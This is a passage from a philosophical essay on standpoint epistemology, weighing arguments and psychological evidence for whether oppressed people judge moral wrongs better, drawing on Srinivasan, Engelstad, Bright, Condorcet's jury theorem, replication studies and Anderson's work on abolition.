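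Tilton argues against the thesis by comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller argued in her 1975 book that rape was a means of social control. But she also tended to repeat the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as Angela Davis pointed out. Davis argued that the myth harmed Black women too, because it was tied to an image of them as promiscuous that made their reports of assault seem less believable. The historian Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had criticized the myth and linked it to that image in 1972. Brownmiller's race therefore helps explain her mistake but cannot have made it inevitable.

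Tilton also thinks the thesis does political harm. If privileged people cannot know better, nobody can blame them for their ignorance, and they can even get credit for admitting it. Dror has a similar concern and holds that privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance because they could have overcome it. The thesis would also leave most of the work on overlapping forms of oppression to people who suffer several of them. Few such people become academics, and those who do gain status, which by the same reasoning should start to limit what they can know.

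Tilton therefore rejects the first premise. On her view, being marginalized gives people evidence, a motive to use it, and a kind of friction, as when a Black woman finds that the stereotypes of Black women do not fit her or anyone she knows. These make a standpoint easier to reach. An outsider has to start from other people's lives instead of his own, and may get only part of the way, because standpoints come in degrees. Tilton takes seriously the philosopher Mariana Ortega's warning about "loving, knowing ignorance", in which white feminists read and cite some work by women of color and sincerely believe they now understand these women.

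Lerner's case refutes the idea that white people must be ignorant of such things, but it doesn't show that they learn them without help. In the passage Tilton quotes, Lerner says that Black women saw the connection very clearly and were early to fight lynching. So the case fits Larson's account of an outsider who learns from insiders. The charge that the thesis excuses ignorance is a good reason to dislike it, but not evidence that it is false. A man can be at fault for never asking women about harassment even if their answers could not have taught him everything.

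### What a person learns from being wronged

Vanello defends a more limited claim, which avoids most of Tilton's objections. He argues that being wronged gives a person an understanding of the wrong that nobody else can get in the same way. He starts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches someone what a new type of experience is like and also changes who she takes herself to be.

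Dror could accept that much and reply that the person has learned only about her own feelings. Vanello answers that people also learn from an experience about the thing they are experiencing. On his preferred view of perception, when Mary first sees a red rose, she learns what it is for an object to look red as well as something about her own mind.

People use autobiographical reflection to organize their experiences into a life story and a sense of who they are. A woman whose boss has harassed her has to fit that experience into her story, which can hurt long after the harassment has stopped. Vanello counts this pain as part of the wrong, so he thinks she understands part of the wrong by knowing what the pain is like.

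She may also be able to draw from her own life a general understanding of the wrong, which others can use. But Vanello quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who says that all who suffer evil are equally qualified to attest to their suffering but far from equal in their ability to explain it to others. A bystander has a different ability. Someone who sees a man rubbing himself against a woman on a bus may recognize at once, without reasoning, that this is wrong, but does not have to make it part of her own history.

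Vanello compares Holocaust survivors with historians. A historian can explain how widespread European antisemitism prepared the way for the murders. But if the evil of the Holocaust consists partly in what it did to survivors for the rest of their lives, the historian's account leaves out part of that evil unless it draws on survivors.

The comparison is persuasive about what survivors contribute, but people also want to hear from survivors because they were eyewitnesses and are owed respect. Replacing a survivor with an actor who had memorized her testimony would be wrong, even though the audience would hear the same words. Vanello can accept this, since he says only that people value survivors partly for what they know. But these other reasons make the comparison weaker evidence that people cannot gain survivors' understanding even after survivors have described it.

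Vanello does not claim that oppressed people have an overall epistemic privilege, and the understanding he describes is limited, at least at first, to the specific wrong a person has suffered. His account therefore supports the narrow moral claim but not the broad one. Outsiders can gain some of this understanding by listening and using their imagination, but never all of it. He suggests that people who have reflected on being wronged can act as "moral trainers" who teach others to recognize the same wrong elsewhere. He also thinks that outsiders who don't make the effort to learn remain responsible for what they do.

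An outsider can therefore know that harassment damages a person's sense of herself, and that this is part of why it is wrong. He lacks only full knowledge of what the damage is like, but that gap could easily lead him to set the compensation too low.

### Recognizing a wrong nobody has described

Walter and Mossner think outsiders miss more than this. They use the philosopher Peter Goldie's example of a man who believes the ice on a lake is dangerous because he knows how thick it is. Then he slips, hears it crack, and thinks of the danger with fear. Goldie held that the content of the man's thought has changed, and that it is not just the old thought with a feeling added. If so, Larson is wrong to say that secondhand knowledge has the same content as firsthand knowledge.

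Walter and Mossner then argue that the difference affects what people can recognize. Harassment has no fixed list of outward signs. A remark or a touch may be flirtation in one setting and harassment in another, partly depending on how the other person experiences it. An outsider can learn from testimony that groping and catcalling count, and add each new example to a mental checklist. But the checklist doesn't cover a senior woman telling a junior colleague at lunch that with lips like hers she could get away with anything, and nobody reacting. They think that people with the relevant experience can sense the pattern as a whole, while outsiders will keep missing cases. The writer Julia Serano, whom they cite, knew before her transition that men sexualized women, but she assumed they were expressing sexual interest in a rude and adolescent way. She says she fully appreciated what it meant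 only when men started treating her as a woman.

However, people often learn to recognize things that can't be put in a checklist. A doctor learns from many examples to spot an illness she has never had, and someone who has heard harassment complaints for twenty years may be better at judging the lunch remark than a young woman in her first job. Serano's case doesn't settle the matter either, because her transition gave her new feelings but also new evidence, in the form of things men had not said to her before.

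Walter and Mossner have a better argument about what would happen if insiders stopped talking. Jane could still work out some mathematical results for herself if mathematicians stopped sharing them. But if Black people stopped telling her about their lives, she could not make up the loss by thinking harder or by having their experiences herself. She could still learn something by observing how others treat them, or by imagining their experiences from similar ones of her own, as a woman whom people have disbelieved might imagine what that is like for an asylum seeker. But she could not reliably learn in either way about a form of mistreatment that she had never seen or heard of.

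### What a panel could know without them

Suppose a hospital appoints a panel to decide how staff should treat women in labour, and nobody on the panel has given birth. If Dror and Larson are right, the panel could in principle learn everything about the wrongs of mistreatment that is relevant to its decisions. It would have to listen in Larson's sense, which means talking with women who have been mistreated and letting their answers change its questions, rather than only reading complaints. If Vanello is right, the panel would still understand somewhat less than those women about how bad the mistreatment was, but it could allow for this by giving their descriptions more weight than its own impressions.

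But a panel can only hear what people are able and willing to say. A Cornell committee on working conditions in 1973 could have interviewed every secretary on campus and still heard mostly "personal" reasons for leaving, because the women had no name for the problem and some were ashamed of it. The same could happen now with a wrong that nobody has yet described. A woman on the hospital panel who had given birth might not recognize it either, and she could not speak for all mothers. Still, she might feel uneasy about a new procedure and say so before there were any complaints to read, whereas a panel without her would first have to realize there was something to ask about.

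## Does oppression also distort moral judgment, and who can tell?

Putting a mother on the hospital panel helps only if she tends to feel uneasy about things that are actually wrong. After years of deferring to doctors, she might feel uneasy about patients who complain rather than about what staff do to them. If oppression harms people's judgment in some ways and improves it in others, someone also has to be able to tell the good judgments from the bad ones.

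### Learning to accept mistreatment

Oppressed people who are kept out of school get less practice in following arguments and have fewer ways to check what they hear. People also tend to want less when they can get less. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences, and the stock example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose family has never let her take a job may sincerely say that she doesn't want one, and she may be right. But she might well have said so even if a job would have suited her, so her statement is weaker evidence than the same statement from a woman who had the choice.

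People can also come to believe that they deserve what is done to them. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan imagines a woman named Radha who lives in rural India and whose husband, Krishnan, regularly beats her. Afterwards he often says that he regrets having to do it, but that she was not obedient or caring enough. Radha feels humiliated and guilty. Her parents, elders and friends think the beatings must be her fault, and she has never met anyone who disagrees. She has also thought hard about it and concluded that, given the natural roles of men and women, wives who misbehave deserve to be beaten.

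Radha is a problem for standpoint theorists because she has most of what is supposed to help oppressed people understand their oppression. She knows as well as anyone what Krishnan does to her and how it feels. She has strong reason to study his moods, and she knows what other people in her position think. Yet she is wrong about her own oppression, which even the narrow moral claim would lead us to expect her to judge well. Her feelings don't help her, since she feels the guilt her neighbours would expect her to feel.

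Srinivasan excuses Radha for her belief but denies that it is justified. She uses the case to defend externalism, the view that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer cannot discover by introspection, such as whether her way of forming beliefs reliably leads to the truth. Radha reasons as well as could be expected of anyone in her place, but the people she trusts, her moral emotions and her own reflection all lead her to the same falsehood.

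A theorist who claims only that marginalized people tend to judge better can accept that some of them are like Radha, but it matters how many. Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites the psychologist John Jost's estimate that 40 or 50 percent of the members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, have an unconscious bias in favour of more advantaged groups over their own. The studies she lists include ones on how poor people view the rich, how darker-skinned Chileans view lighter-skinned ones, and how gay people view straight people.

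This is weaker evidence against standpoint theory than it looks. Tests of unconscious bias measure quick associations, which may differ from a person's considered view of what is fair. The estimate also lacks a comparison. If 45 percent of poor people favoured the rich, but 70 percent of rich people did too, the poor would still be less biased, and standpoint theorists claim only a relative advantage. Engelstad also cites stronger evidence, from research in which surprisingly many marginalized people openly held beliefs that justify the existing order.

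Such beliefs can comfort people. Engelstad quotes the philosopher Susan Brison, who survived a rape and an attempted murder, on why women often blame themselves after an assault. It can hurt less to think that you did something wrong than that somebody could attack you at any time just because you are a woman. Doubting the existing order also takes effort, and a person who does so can lose her family's support.

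### Humility, exhaustion and hopelessness

José Medina makes the best-known case that oppression improves people's intellectual character. As Engelstad describes his view, privileged people tend to be closed-minded, arrogant and lazy about finding things out, because the world mostly fits what they already believe, others take their word for things, and they can get by without knowing much about how other people live. For a long time, for example, most men did not have to know how the housework got done. Marginalized people tend to have the opposite traits. Since others rarely treat them as authorities, they learn to qualify their beliefs and notice the gaps in what they know. Medina is describing tendencies, so his view allows for the many oppressed people who lack these virtues. He also accepts that oppression can damage a person's character.

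Engelstad argues that the conditions he describes produce vices as easily as virtues. Someone nobody treats as an authority may become humble, or may start believing everything powerful people say. Someone who struggles to get by may become curious about how the system works, or may be too tired to ask about it.

Engelstad adds a vice she calls epistemic hopelessness, which she thinks is specific to oppressed people. It is the sense that there is no point in even trying to understand one's situation. This differs from concluding that the situation is hopeless, which may be true and may take careful thought. Her main example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's work on the Crow, a Native American people. After being forced onto reservations, the Crow could no longer hunt buffalo or wage ritual war, the activities around which they had organized their social ranks and much of their daily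 work. They had suffered an obvious injustice, but Engelstad thinks they were worse placed than people normally are to explain what was wrong with their new life or how it could be better.

She doesn't conclude that the advantage is an illusion. She imagines a poor single mother who is so exhausted that she blames herself for her troubles and tells herself to keep her chin up. The mother has the relevant experiences all along, but only when her child is older does she have time to think about them. She asks why nurseries cost so much and why her employer was so unhelpful whenever the child was ill, and she ends up campaigning for single parents. If her case is typical, some of the best judges of a hardship will be people who have recently got out of it, and a survey of people still going through it will miss a lot.

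Engelstad thinks that people can overcome these vices more reliably by working together, as women did in the consciousness-raising groups of the 1970s. A woman finds it harder to dismiss her own view when others share it, and a group that plans to act has a strong reason to get its facts right. But Radha's friends made things worse, because they had all learned the same lesson. Engelstad grants that a group can fail to correct its members or make them overconfident.

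So Medina's claim is plausible for marginalized people who have some time and safety, and who know someone willing to question what everyone around them believes. But oppression tends to take these things away.

### Does a group have a point of view?

Some critics doubt that the members of a marginalized group share a perspective. Susan Hekman and Susan Haack charged standpoint theorists with essentialism, an objection that Tilton and Toole discuss in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*. According to this objection, a theorist must find some feature that all members of a group have, and nobody else has, to explain the group's advantage.

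The biological differences between men and women do not plausibly give women a general advantage as knowers, and sexists have always liked the idea that women think differently by nature. Tilton and Toole say that standpoint theorists mostly avoided this idea and appealed to shared experience instead. But women's experiences differ too. Nancy Hartsock relied on women's unpaid work at home, which rich women could pay other women to do. Patricia Hill Collins described a Black feminist standpoint partly in response to this problem, but Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability. If theorists keep dividing groups in this way, each person may end up with a standpoint of her own.

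The critics ask for more than the epistemic advantage thesis requires. The thesis describes only a tendency, so it is enough that many members of the group have the relevant experience. Milanovich treats a shared social location as a simplified model, which can be informative even though it fits no member exactly. Differences within a group can also be useful. A rich woman and a poor woman who compare how their doctors treat them may be able to separate the effects of sexism from those of poverty.

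But a tendency in a group may be weak evidence about any particular member. Two American law professors disagreed about a version of this problem in the late 1980s. In "Looking to the Bottom" (1987), Mari Matsuda argued that anyone who wants to know what justice requires should look to the experience of people who have suffered injustice, and treat it as a source of legal norms as well as facts. She applied this to reparations claims, including those of Japanese Americans whom the United States had interned during the Second World War. Courts usually look for a particular wrongdoer, a particular victim and a fairly recent injury. The claimants saw a wrong that had harmed a whole community and had lasted long after the camps closed, and Matsuda thought the law should draw on their view.

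In "Racial Critiques of Legal Academia" (1989), Randall Kennedy, who is Black, challenged the claim by Matsuda and others that minority scholars bring a distinctive and valuable perspective to the law. He argued that people of the same race differ too much in their lives and opinions for race to be a good proxy for insight, and that readers should judge scholarship on its merits.

Much of what each says is compatible with the other's position. The internees shared the relevant experience, and anyone drafting a reparations law should ask them about it. But it doesn't follow that a Black professor who grew up in comfort understands poverty better than a white colleague who grew up poor. Kennedy's objection is strongest when people use race in place of an experience they could ask about. It is weaker when nobody yet knows which experiences matter, because a mixed group is then more likely to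 include someone who has had them. Even so, the members who get to speak for a group are often its elite, a problem the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò raises in Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022).

### Better by whose standards?

Suppose Radha meets a campaigner who tells her that nobody deserves to be beaten. Each woman thinks the other's upbringing has misled her. If social location shapes what everyone believes, and even what they count as good evidence, it is hard to see how a standpoint theorist can say that the campaigner sees more clearly.

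Philosophers call this problem the bias paradox. Standpoint theorists criticize powerful people's views as biased. But if every view is biased, bias can't be what is wrong with powerful people's views in particular. And if we can compare views from an unbiased position, not all knowledge is situated.

Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, concludes that standpoint theory is "clearly and unavoidably relativist". Her argument, as Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, sets it out, has three steps:

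1. Whether a belief is justified depends on a socially situated perspective.
2. The belief that one standpoint is better than another also needs justification.
3. So that belief too can be justified only from some perspective, and there is no neutral way to rank standpoints.

This is milder than the relativism people usually worry about, which holds that all standpoints are equally correct. Ashton allows us to say that one standpoint is better than another, as long as we admit we are judging from a standpoint ourselves. Cormick compares this to the view of the philosopher Richard Rorty, who readily condemned the Nazis but said he did so by his own liberal standards.

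Standpoint theorists have generally resisted the label, partly for a practical reason. Cormick cites the philosopher Catharine Saint-Croix, who points out that circular justifications do little to persuade people in power to change. For example, telling a factory owner that the workers' standpoint is best from the workers' standpoint will not persuade him.

The Marxist Michael Löwy tried to avoid the circle. He held that social scientists always reason from a class position, so they cannot settle their disagreements neutrally. But he thought the workers' position was more reliable because workers need the truth about society, whereas owners benefit from illusions. Cormick replies that this argument assumes that workers are oppressed, which owners deny and which, on Löwy's view, nobody can settle neutrally. Cormick takes the resulting dilemma from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh. If we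 have to adopt the workers' standpoint to see that it is best, the argument is circular. If we can see this without adopting it, we must already know the truth about capitalism, so we didn't need the standpoint.

Cormick's own solution is to test a standpoint the way we test a clock. We check a clock when we know the time from another source, and then trust it when we don't. Similarly, we can find out which kinds of group have noticed problems we now know to be real, and include such groups when we investigate something new. He relies on Medina's discussion of mock-jury experiments but admits that such studies are far from establishing a general claim about diverse groups.

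Ashton's argument also depends on the first step applying to every belief. Toole's definition of situated knowledge covers only certain propositions, and claims about a group's record may not be among them. Dates and documents largely settle whether secretaries complained about harassment before their employers acknowledged it, and people at any social location can look these up. A standpoint theorist who excludes such claims from situated knowledge avoids relativism about them, but she can no longer dismiss a critic of her evidence solely because of his social location.

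Externalists can also reply that a person can know something without being able to prove it to anyone else. In another of Srinivasan's examples, Charles, a young man from a working-class background, becomes a fellow of an Oxford college. A colleague is surprised that someone from a state school is so well-spoken, and Charles hears that the other fellows call him "Chavvy Charles". He complains to the Warden, who also has a working-class background and tells him that nobody meant any harm and that he is being oversensitive. Srinivasan thinks Charles still knows that the college is classist, because he can reliably recognize classism and the Warden can't.

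But Srinivasan can stipulate which of them is reliable because she made up the story. Nobody at a real college could do that, and an oversensitive Charles would feel just as sure. She accepts that Charles is being slightly dogmatic, and that the same habit could mislead him elsewhere. She also mentions a white person who is used to privilege and has a hunch that she is facing racial discrimination when people merely treat her as an equal. Externalism explains how Charles could know something the Warden doesn't, but it doesn't help a third person decide which of them to believe.

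### Who decides that somebody has a standpoint?

An observer may settle such cases in favor of whoever agrees with her. If she already thinks that the college is classist, she will say that Charles has achieved a standpoint and the Warden hasn't. Liam Kofi Bright fears that the achievement thesis encourages this. A theorist can claim to speak for a marginalized group while counting only the members who share her opinions. Bright compares this to what W. E. B. Du Bois called "car window sociology", forming a view of people by glancing at them while passing through.

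Bright's alternative is the majority vote, with the leader acting like a good union representative, who puts forward the members' view whether or not he shares it. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), Bright also uses the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, to argue that this majority view often deserves deference.

The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority in a group of three will be right about 65 percent of the time, and in a group of 101, about 98 percent. So a large group can be very reliable even if its members are only slightly better than a coin toss.

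But the theorem works in reverse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters will be right about 2 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that Condorcet assumed voters were both competent and independent. The women Radha knows might be neither. They are likely to be wrong about whether a wife deserves a beating, and if they all learned their view from the same elders, asking a hundred of them adds little to asking one. Bright claims only that real cases of oppression often meet the right conditions, so Radha is no counterexample. But someone has to check whether a given case meets them, and for a moral question that is hard to do without already having a view about the answer.

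Milanovich's main objection is that most members of a marginalized group can believe propaganda or pseudoscience, or be prejudiced against another marginalized group. Bright's leader would then have to speak up for the prejudice. Milanovich also thinks Bright misunderstands what it means to achieve a standpoint. On Bright's reading, it means accepting a view that somebody has already settled. For Milanovich, it means developing an analysis, always open to revision, of how one's position has shaped one's beliefs. Feminists had a standpoint forty years ago and have one today, although the analysis has changed. If the analysis fails to represent the experience of the people it is about, it is empirically inadequate and cannot provide the critique that a standpoint should.

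This is a good answer as long as someone tests the analysis against people's experience. But Milanovich also says that what counts as an achievement depends largely on the standards of the community deliberating. If that community consists mostly of academics, Bright's worry applies again. A reviewer raised a similar problem, asking who recognizes distorted beliefs and why that person's recognition is not distorted too. Milanovich answers that nobody has an undistorted position and that recognizing oppression is a job for many people, not just sociologists. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell us what to do when those people disagree.

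### Checks that do not assume the answer

To break the circle, a theorist needs a test she can apply before she knows people's opinions on the disputed question. She could decide in advance what a person needs to judge well, such as time to reflect, no fear of punishment for speaking, and a chance to hear from people in a similar position who disagree with one another. An interviewer could check for these conditions without asking for the person's opinion. The theorist would then have to count the opinions of everyone who met them, including opinions she disliked. The Warden might well meet the conditions, in which case his view would be evidence against Charles's.

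Another test is how people's judgments change when their circumstances improve. Suppose most women who had agreed with Radha stopped doing so after they had an income and a safe place to live, and hardly any women made the opposite change. This would suggest that fear and dependence had sustained the old belief. But new surroundings bring their own pressures, and a woman living in a refuge may adopt the staff's opinions. The evidence would be stronger if women who had left by different routes changed their minds in the same direction.

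Cormick's test of past performance is easy to apply to factual judgments. If Radha thinks Krishnan will stop beating her once she is obedient enough, she can find out whether he does. The test is harder to apply to moral judgments because we need to know some of the right answers already. We could use questions on which nearly everyone now agrees, such as whether slavery is wrong, but agreement can be mistaken, as it was among the people Radha knew. We are also more likely to remember the times when marginalized people were right and others eventually agreed. For a fair test, a researcher would have to choose past disputes without looking at how they ended, and count the marginalized people's mistakes as carefully as their successes.

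## What do experiments and history show about who judges better?

A psychologist can't easily test which of two groups makes better moral judgments, because people don't agree on the correct answers to disputed moral questions. If she scores the groups against her own opinions, she measures how far each group agrees with her, and if she uses majority opinion instead, a group that has noticed something the majority missed will score lower for it.

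Psychologists have mostly studied things that are close to moral judgment and easier to measure, but not the same as judging well. They have tested what people know about injustice and how well they read other people's feelings, and they have asked how people feel about stigmatized groups other than their own.

### Knowledge of injustice

Black Americans generally report more racism than white Americans do. In *The Marley hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013) tested whether ignorance of history helps to explain this. White students at a midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities judged whether statements about the past were true or invented. They were scored on how well they told the two apart, so a student could not do well simply by believing every story of racism. The white students did worse. They also saw less racism, both in particular incidents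 and in society at large, and the gap in knowledge statistically accounted for part of that difference.

Students at a historically Black university may learn more Black history there, so the difference the study found could reflect the school rather than race. Bonam and colleagues therefore tested Black and white students at the same racially diverse university, and again the white students knew less. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, 2018) reports two retests in another region. Neither found a significant difference in knowledge, and the gap was far smaller than in the earlier work. FORRT's *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this as a failure to replicate Bonam's result.

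Ethan Zell, one of the researchers who ran the retests, suspected that the white samples differed politically. PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* describes his follow-up, in which 463 white adults judged 16 statements about Black history. Republicans' weaker knowledge seemed to explain part of why they saw less racism than Democrats did. If Zell is right, whether Black people outscore white people on such a quiz depends a good deal on which white people take it.

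Only the quiz in these studies has known correct answers, and seeing more racism is a sign of better judgment only if the racism is there.

Questions about money have clearer answers. In *Americans misperceive racial economic equality* (2017), Kraus, Rucker and Richeson asked 1,377 Black and white Americans with high or low incomes to estimate how Black and white people compared on several economic measures, now and in the past. *Study Finds White People Wildly Overestimate Racial Economic Equality* (Rankin, 2017) reports that the average Black family had about $5 of wealth for every $100 a white family had, and about $57 of income for every $100 of a white family's income. Participants overestimated current equality by about 25 percent on average. Wealthy white people's estimates were the least accurate, as standpoint theorists would predict.

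But Black participants also overestimated present equality, and they tended to underestimate past equality. Those with more racially mixed social networks overestimated present equality more, which counts somewhat against the idea that an "outsider within" judges best. Perhaps Black people with mixed networks are better off than most and judge by the people they know.

Later studies have also found the overestimate, though its size depends on how researchers ask the question. *Framing, Context, and the Misperception of Black-White Wealth Inequality* reports errors ranging from 35 to more than 60 percentage points across ten versions of the wealth question. In a 2019 follow-up described by the Association for Psychological Science, a broadly representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans was off by about 80 points.

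People who are alert to injustice in general can still be wrong about particular cases. *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* (2014) reports that people of all kinds guessed that Asian Americans earned slightly less than white Americans, when in fact they earned more. Those who believed more strongly that white people were privileged made larger errors, because they applied a theory that is right about many things to a case where it was wrong.

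Outsiders can also learn these facts. Callaghan, Harouni and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions*, gave some people data on the racial wealth gap and others a story about a single Black family coping with inequality. The data made people's estimates of the gap more accurate for at least 18 months, while the story did not change them. The story may still have taught readers something about what the gap does to a family, which their estimates of its size would not show.

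People can also draw different conclusions from the same surroundings. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* (2025) compares survey answers from counties with more and less Black poverty. Where the Black poverty rate was about ten percentage points higher, the odds that a Black resident believed the races had equal opportunity were 11 percent lower, while the odds for a white resident were 13 percent higher. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the result for white residents was no longer statistically significant, but the contrast between Black and white residents remained.

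Hispanic residents, however, resembled white residents, with odds 17 percent higher. Hispanic people are also marginalized, yet living near poor Black people did not make these residents more doubtful about Black people's opportunities. If we assume the doubters are right, this fits the narrow moral claim better than the broad one.

### Reading other people

If powerless people have to watch others closely, power might make people worse at doing so. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their forehead. A third of the people who had recalled having power drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others.

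Later researchers had trouble reproducing such results. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records a failed retest by Many Labs 3, a project in which about 20 research teams repeated well-known experiments. In the original experiment, the two groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect. Among nearly 3,000 new participants, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

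In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead task in person and adapted it for online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the expected direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85 (1 means no difference), with plausible values from 0.55 to 1.33. The data are compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

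These failures are weak evidence about lifelong subordination, because remembering one time when someone had power over you is very different from spending years under a boss you can't risk annoying. But they do remove what looked like experimental support for the idea.

Studies of social class come closer to people's actual positions in society. *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, Côté and Keltner, 2010) reports three. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Upper-Class People Have Trouble Recognizing Others’ Emotions*, university employees with more education were worse at identifying emotions in photographs of faces. In another, students who ranked themselves lower in society judged a partner's emotions more accurately. In the third, students compared themselves with people at the top or bottom of society, to make them feel lower or higher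 in status. Those who felt lower were better at naming emotions from photographs of eyes.

Deveney, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?*, tried this with more than 10,000 people. In their first sample, of 179 Americans, the comparison exercise did not change where people ranked themselves, so it could not test the idea, but people who ranked themselves lower read eyes slightly better. In three much larger online samples, where the researchers measured class by education or childhood family income, they found either no relationship or a small one in the opposite direction. For example, better-educated people were slightly better at telling facial expressions apart.

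American studies that ask people to rank their own social status have given more support to the original finding. PsyPost's *Individuals perceiving their social status as higher tend to be worse* describes one with 1,197 adults. *Social Class, Sex, and the Ability to Recognize Emotions* (Brener, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a preregistered retest with 418 people, but only among the men. If low status trained people to read faces, we would expect to see the pattern in women too.

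The pattern also seems to change outside the United States. *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy* (Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,440 people, mostly students, in 12 countries. Participants rated the emotions of a person who was often shown in a group, and those who placed themselves higher in society did slightly better. The gap between the bottom and top of a ten-rung status ladder was only about 0.15 points on a seven-point accuracy scale. But in the American part of the sample, higher-status people again did worse on a simpler count of right and wrong answers.

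The finding that survives is a modest tendency for Americans who see themselves as lower in status to read faces better. This is weak support for an advantage from marginalization, because how people rank themselves depends on whom they compare themselves with. A graduate student surrounded by richer friends may rank herself low, and a cleaner who compares herself with her neighbours may rank herself in the middle.

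The answer key can also distort the results. Kafetsios and colleagues gave some participants a standard face test and scored it by consensus, so an answer earned more credit the more it matched what others had said. Suppose a few people had learned, from long practice with difficult employers, to see the contempt behind a polite smile. If most people saw only friendliness, those few would get the lowest scores for that face.

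### Sympathy for other stigmatized groups

The broad moral claim would gain support if people who had suffered one kind of discrimination became better at recognizing other kinds. The psychologists Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson studied when this happens in *Coalition or Derogation?* (2012), which reports five studies. In the first two, Black and Latino Americans who perceived more discrimination against their own group tended to feel closer to the other group, especially if they attributed their bad experiences to race. In the other three, Asian American or Latino participants who had just thought about discrimination against their own group generally had warmer attitudes towards other racial minorities.

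This result was encouraging, but all the groups were racial minorities. Craig, Richeson and others got a different result when the groups faced different kinds of prejudice. Behavioral Scientist's *Looking for Similarities Can Bring Marginalized Groups Together* explains that white women reminded of sexism may show more bias in favour of white people, and straight members of racial minorities reminded of racism may become more negative about gay people. The usual explanation is that people who feel their group is threatened become defensive and favour it over others.

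So thinking about one's own oppression can make a person either more or less sympathetic to someone else's. Seeing the two as similar seems to help. Researchers have increased support for another group by pointing out what its treatment has in common with the participants' own, or just by getting people into the habit of looking for similarities. But people who need someone to point out the similarity have not learned it from experiencing discrimination.

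Other psychologists have compared people stigmatized in several ways, by race, gender and sexual orientation, with people stigmatized in one way or none. Those with several stigmatized identities, particularly all three, were more supportive of alliances among marginalized groups. Those with only one did not differ significantly from those with none. Perhaps people who have met several kinds of prejudice have more chance to notice what those prejudices have in common. Or people with three stigmatized identities may be more supportive because they belong to more of the groups that an alliance would help.

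This work mostly measures attitudes a few minutes after a reminder, and the failure of the power experiments is a reason not to rely too heavily on brief reminders. Researchers have also begun to doubt that shared suffering is the best basis for an alliance. *Strength-Based Solidarity* (2025), a review article, proposes building on marginalized groups' shared strengths instead. The mixed results roughly fit Craig and Richeson's view that discrimination can push people either way, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that discrimination reliably makes people better judges of every kind of injustice.

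### How well do professional philosophers do?

The epistemic advantage thesis is comparative, so the quality of educated elites' judgment also matters. Philosophers are a useful group to test, since some of them study moral problems for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested them without a list of correct moral answers. They changed something that should make no moral difference and checked whether people's judgments changed.

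Their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), varied the order of the questions. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one case you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the push first and condemn it are more likely to condemn turning the trolley too. Their judgments therefore depend partly on the order in which they read the cases.

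The order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of other academics and people outside universities. It even affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed, which suggests that some had chosen a principle to fit the answers they had just given.

In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better with time to reflect. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case. The study also included a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 over a gamble, but they prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one under which 400 will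 die. The order and wording of the problems substantially affected philosophers' answers, and no less than they affected those of other academics. The effects were not reduced by waiting, already knowing the problems, or claiming expertise on them.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann reported results slightly more favorable to ethicists in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). They tested for five biases and found that ethicists were prone to some of them but did a little better than laypeople in some cases.

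This is a good reason to doubt that philosophical training makes people's first reactions to difficult cases much more reliable. It does not show that a housecleaner would do better, since laypeople were swayed too. And philosophers may be better at things these experiments did not test, such as noticing that an argument proves too much. A researcher could give the same kind of test to people at different social locations, using cases about work or policing instead of trolleys. But it would detect only unstable judgments, and Radha, who was sure that disobedient wives deserve to be beaten, might give the same answer whatever order the cases came in.

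### What enslaved people added to the case against slavery

People once disagreed about the morality of slavery but no longer do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) examines how Britain came to abolish slavery.

Anderson asks whether people changed their minds in a way that corrected a known source of error, rather than starting from a list of moral truths and checking who believed them. Power is one such source, because people who can make others serve them easily mistake what they want for what they are owed. Moral argument alone does little to correct this error, since a slaveholder can accept that all men have rights and then find a reason why the people he enslaves are an exception. So Anderson thinks moral learning often requires what she calls contention, in which people press claims against those who wrong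 them. Contention includes petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolt as well as argument.

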